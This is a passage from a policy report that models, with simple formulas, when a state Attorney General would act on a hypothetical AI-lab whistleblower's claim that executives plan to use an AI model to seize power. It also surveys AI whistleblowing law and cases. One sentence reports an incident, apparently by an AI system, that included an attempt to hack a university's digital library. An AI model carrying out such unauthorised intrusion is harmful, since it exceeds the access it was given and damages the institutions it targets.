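A public suit based on an uncorroborated report makes no political sense for the Attorney General. It would bring 10 in expected credit and avoid 3 in expected blame, against 108 in expected damage and another 50 in staff time and hostility.

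The quiet inquiry is a much closer decision. It scores −4.5, so the Attorney General does slightly better by ignoring the employee. But it would score above zero if the chance that the employee was right rose from 10 to 19 per cent. One conversation with her might raise it that much, if she could name a colleague who had seen the same thing.

A greater risk of exposure could also change his mind. With p still at 10 per cent, the inquiry breaks even when x reaches 50 per cent. The employee can raise x by keeping proof of when she contacted the office and what she said, or by telling another law enforcement agency. She should see a lawyer first, since AIWI advises employees to get legal help before raising a concern, even inside the company.

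The coming election makes a suit less attractive in this example, but an election could also encourage one. Six months is too short for a verdict, so voters would see only the Attorney General's accusation and the company's denial. An official who expected voters to welcome the accusation might sue on weak evidence and worry about losing later. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Those suits made many of the same claims that states had just settled with Meta, so they were much safer than an untested accusation against executives.

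**The same report in the press.** Publicity changes the best choice from ignoring the report to opening a quiet inquiry. The scores are based on the assumption that coverage makes the claim a little more credible (raising p) and makes it much harder for the Attorney General to pretend later that he had never heard of it (raising x). Either change alone would be enough. The inquiry would score +1 if only p rose and +3.75 if only x rose.

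The suit is still a bad idea, because a news story that relies on the same employee adds little evidence. The case for suing would be stronger if reporters found other witnesses or published documents. The story would also warn the executives, who might destroy evidence before the office asked for it. The office should immediately send a legal demand to preserve records, even if it isn't ready to accuse anyone.

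The Attorney General could also take a public step that is much less demanding than suing, such as signing a joint letter. After the press revealed in August 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, according to AIWI. A joint letter shows voters that an official cares and spreads the risk among many states, but it would be less useful against executives who had already decided to break the law.

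**Documents after re-election.** This is the only situation in which a public suit scores above zero, but a quiet inquiry still scores higher because the office can check whether the documents are real before it accuses anyone. With these numbers, the suit is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 74 per cent. The sensible plan would be to investigate quietly, then sue if the evidence holds up.

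Both the documents and the election matter, but the documents matter more:

- With documents before the election, the suit scores −8.
- With an uncorroborated report after the election, it scores −78.

The documents therefore improve the original score of −145 by 137 points, while waiting until after the election improves it by 67. The documents help more because they change p, which multiplies the credit, the damage and the avoided blame, while the election changes the size of only some of these.

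The election would matter even less to an Attorney General with a safe seat. Rob Bonta led by 31 points in 2026, so it would be reasonable to use the lower figures for damage and hostility before that election too. A study by Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts, described in Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, offers some support for this. It found that presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. The finding may not apply here, because a president gets far more public attention than a state Attorney General and suing executives over a secret plot might be popular.

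A purely political Attorney General would open the quiet inquiry mostly to avoid being blamed later for ignoring the report. If nobody could ever find out that the office had ignored it, the inquiry would score −5 after the press coverage and only +5 with the documents.

### What do practitioners think makes an office act?

People who work with AI whistleblowers are more concerned with expertise than with elections. Abra Ganz, who researches AI whistleblowing, and Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the Attorney General's office must be able to understand a technical claim, "test whether it’s true", and decide what to do about it. An office without that ability might treat a report with a 60 per cent chance of being right the same as one with a 10 per cent chance. The office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert, which should help.

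In an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees that Ganz and Koch cite, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually worried, and the survey came before Bonta's suit against OpenAI. But if employees expect the office to do nothing, some won't report, and the office will have fewer chances to show that it would act.

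Lawyers also disagree about how much legal protection can achieve without a capable enforcer. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on the expert report that preceded SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote that whistleblower protections "enable effective law enforcement". AIWI added in a later guide that it is "equally important" to have an agency with the power to act on reports. The Attorney General has considerable power, so the harder problem in the invented case is whether anyone can check the employee's account before the executives know about it.

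Few former state enforcers seem to have said publicly what would persuade them to act on an AI insider's warning. The closest evidence is the nonprofits' suit against five AI companies, which New Jersey's former attorney general, Matthew Platkin, is leading. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint opens with the Hugging Face incident and other events that news organizations had reported, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. This fits the idea that lawyers prefer several public incidents to one person's secret account. But Platkin now works for private clients and can't issue an investigative subpoena, so he had little choice but to rely on public incidents.

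Lawyers can also move faster when they have a recent case to copy. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, sees "a new willingness to act quickly against AI developers" in the suits that eight states filed in October. The states used familiar laws on deceptive business practices and shared lawyers, which must have reduced the cost to each office. But no state has a recent case about executives using an AI model to seize power, and the Attorney General's office couldn't easily share a confidential allegation with seven other states.

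Insiders' experiences suggest that publicity often gets a response, though not always from an enforcer. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's secrecy agreements. AIWI reports that five senators then wrote to Sam Altman, but that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the commission took any direct action. The commission may have acted in private.

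AIWI has also published 22 cases of insiders who raised concerns about AI or large technology companies. In all six cases where the insiders gave their names, the company changed something. This may overstate how often speaking up works, because AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 it reviewed, and well-known cases are more likely to have had an effect. The other 16 insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. The collection therefore offers a lot of evidence about public disclosures but very little about whether a confidential report to a state office works.

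Some people worry more about false or unfair reports. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that giving whistleblower protection to too many people would let more of them use it unfairly against companies. An allegation against named executives gives a resentful employee or an internal rival an obvious opportunity to do this. The office therefore has a good reason to look for a second source, even if it doesn't care about elections.

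### What the formulas leave out

The formulas leave out the Attorney General's legal duties, such as referring a hotline call to the right authority. The law requires him to make that referral even though it scores −4.5.

These political pressures also don't depend directly on how serious the danger is. A plot that threatened the whole country would give the Attorney General the same political reasons to act as one that threatened a few directors, unless the larger danger brought him more credit or blame. For a warning about advanced AI, this may be the most worrying feature of a purely political decision.

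These political pressures also leave out the employee's safety. If only four people have seen the model's output, almost any question from the state could identify her. She could lose company shares as well as her job. AIWI estimates that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. To protect the employee, the Attorney General's office might delay an otherwise worthwhile inquiry.

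A badly run inquiry could also increase the blame on the Attorney General. In the formulas, any inquiry protects him completely, but a file containing only one polite letter to the company would prove that he knew about the allegation and did almost nothing. He might instead try to share the responsibility by passing the report to the Legislature or the governor, as SB 53 allows if the whistleblower is a covered employee. That could bring in people with more expertise, but it would also give more people a chance to leak the report or warn the executives.

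So many of the inputs are uncertain that someone could choose numbers to justify almost any decision, so the formulas are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what Bonta would do. He may also act on his beliefs about right and wrong, as he seems to have done when he refused to defend the death penalty. An Attorney General might investigate even if it hurt his career because he believed the employee, or ignore her even after the story reached the press because he knew and trusted the executives.
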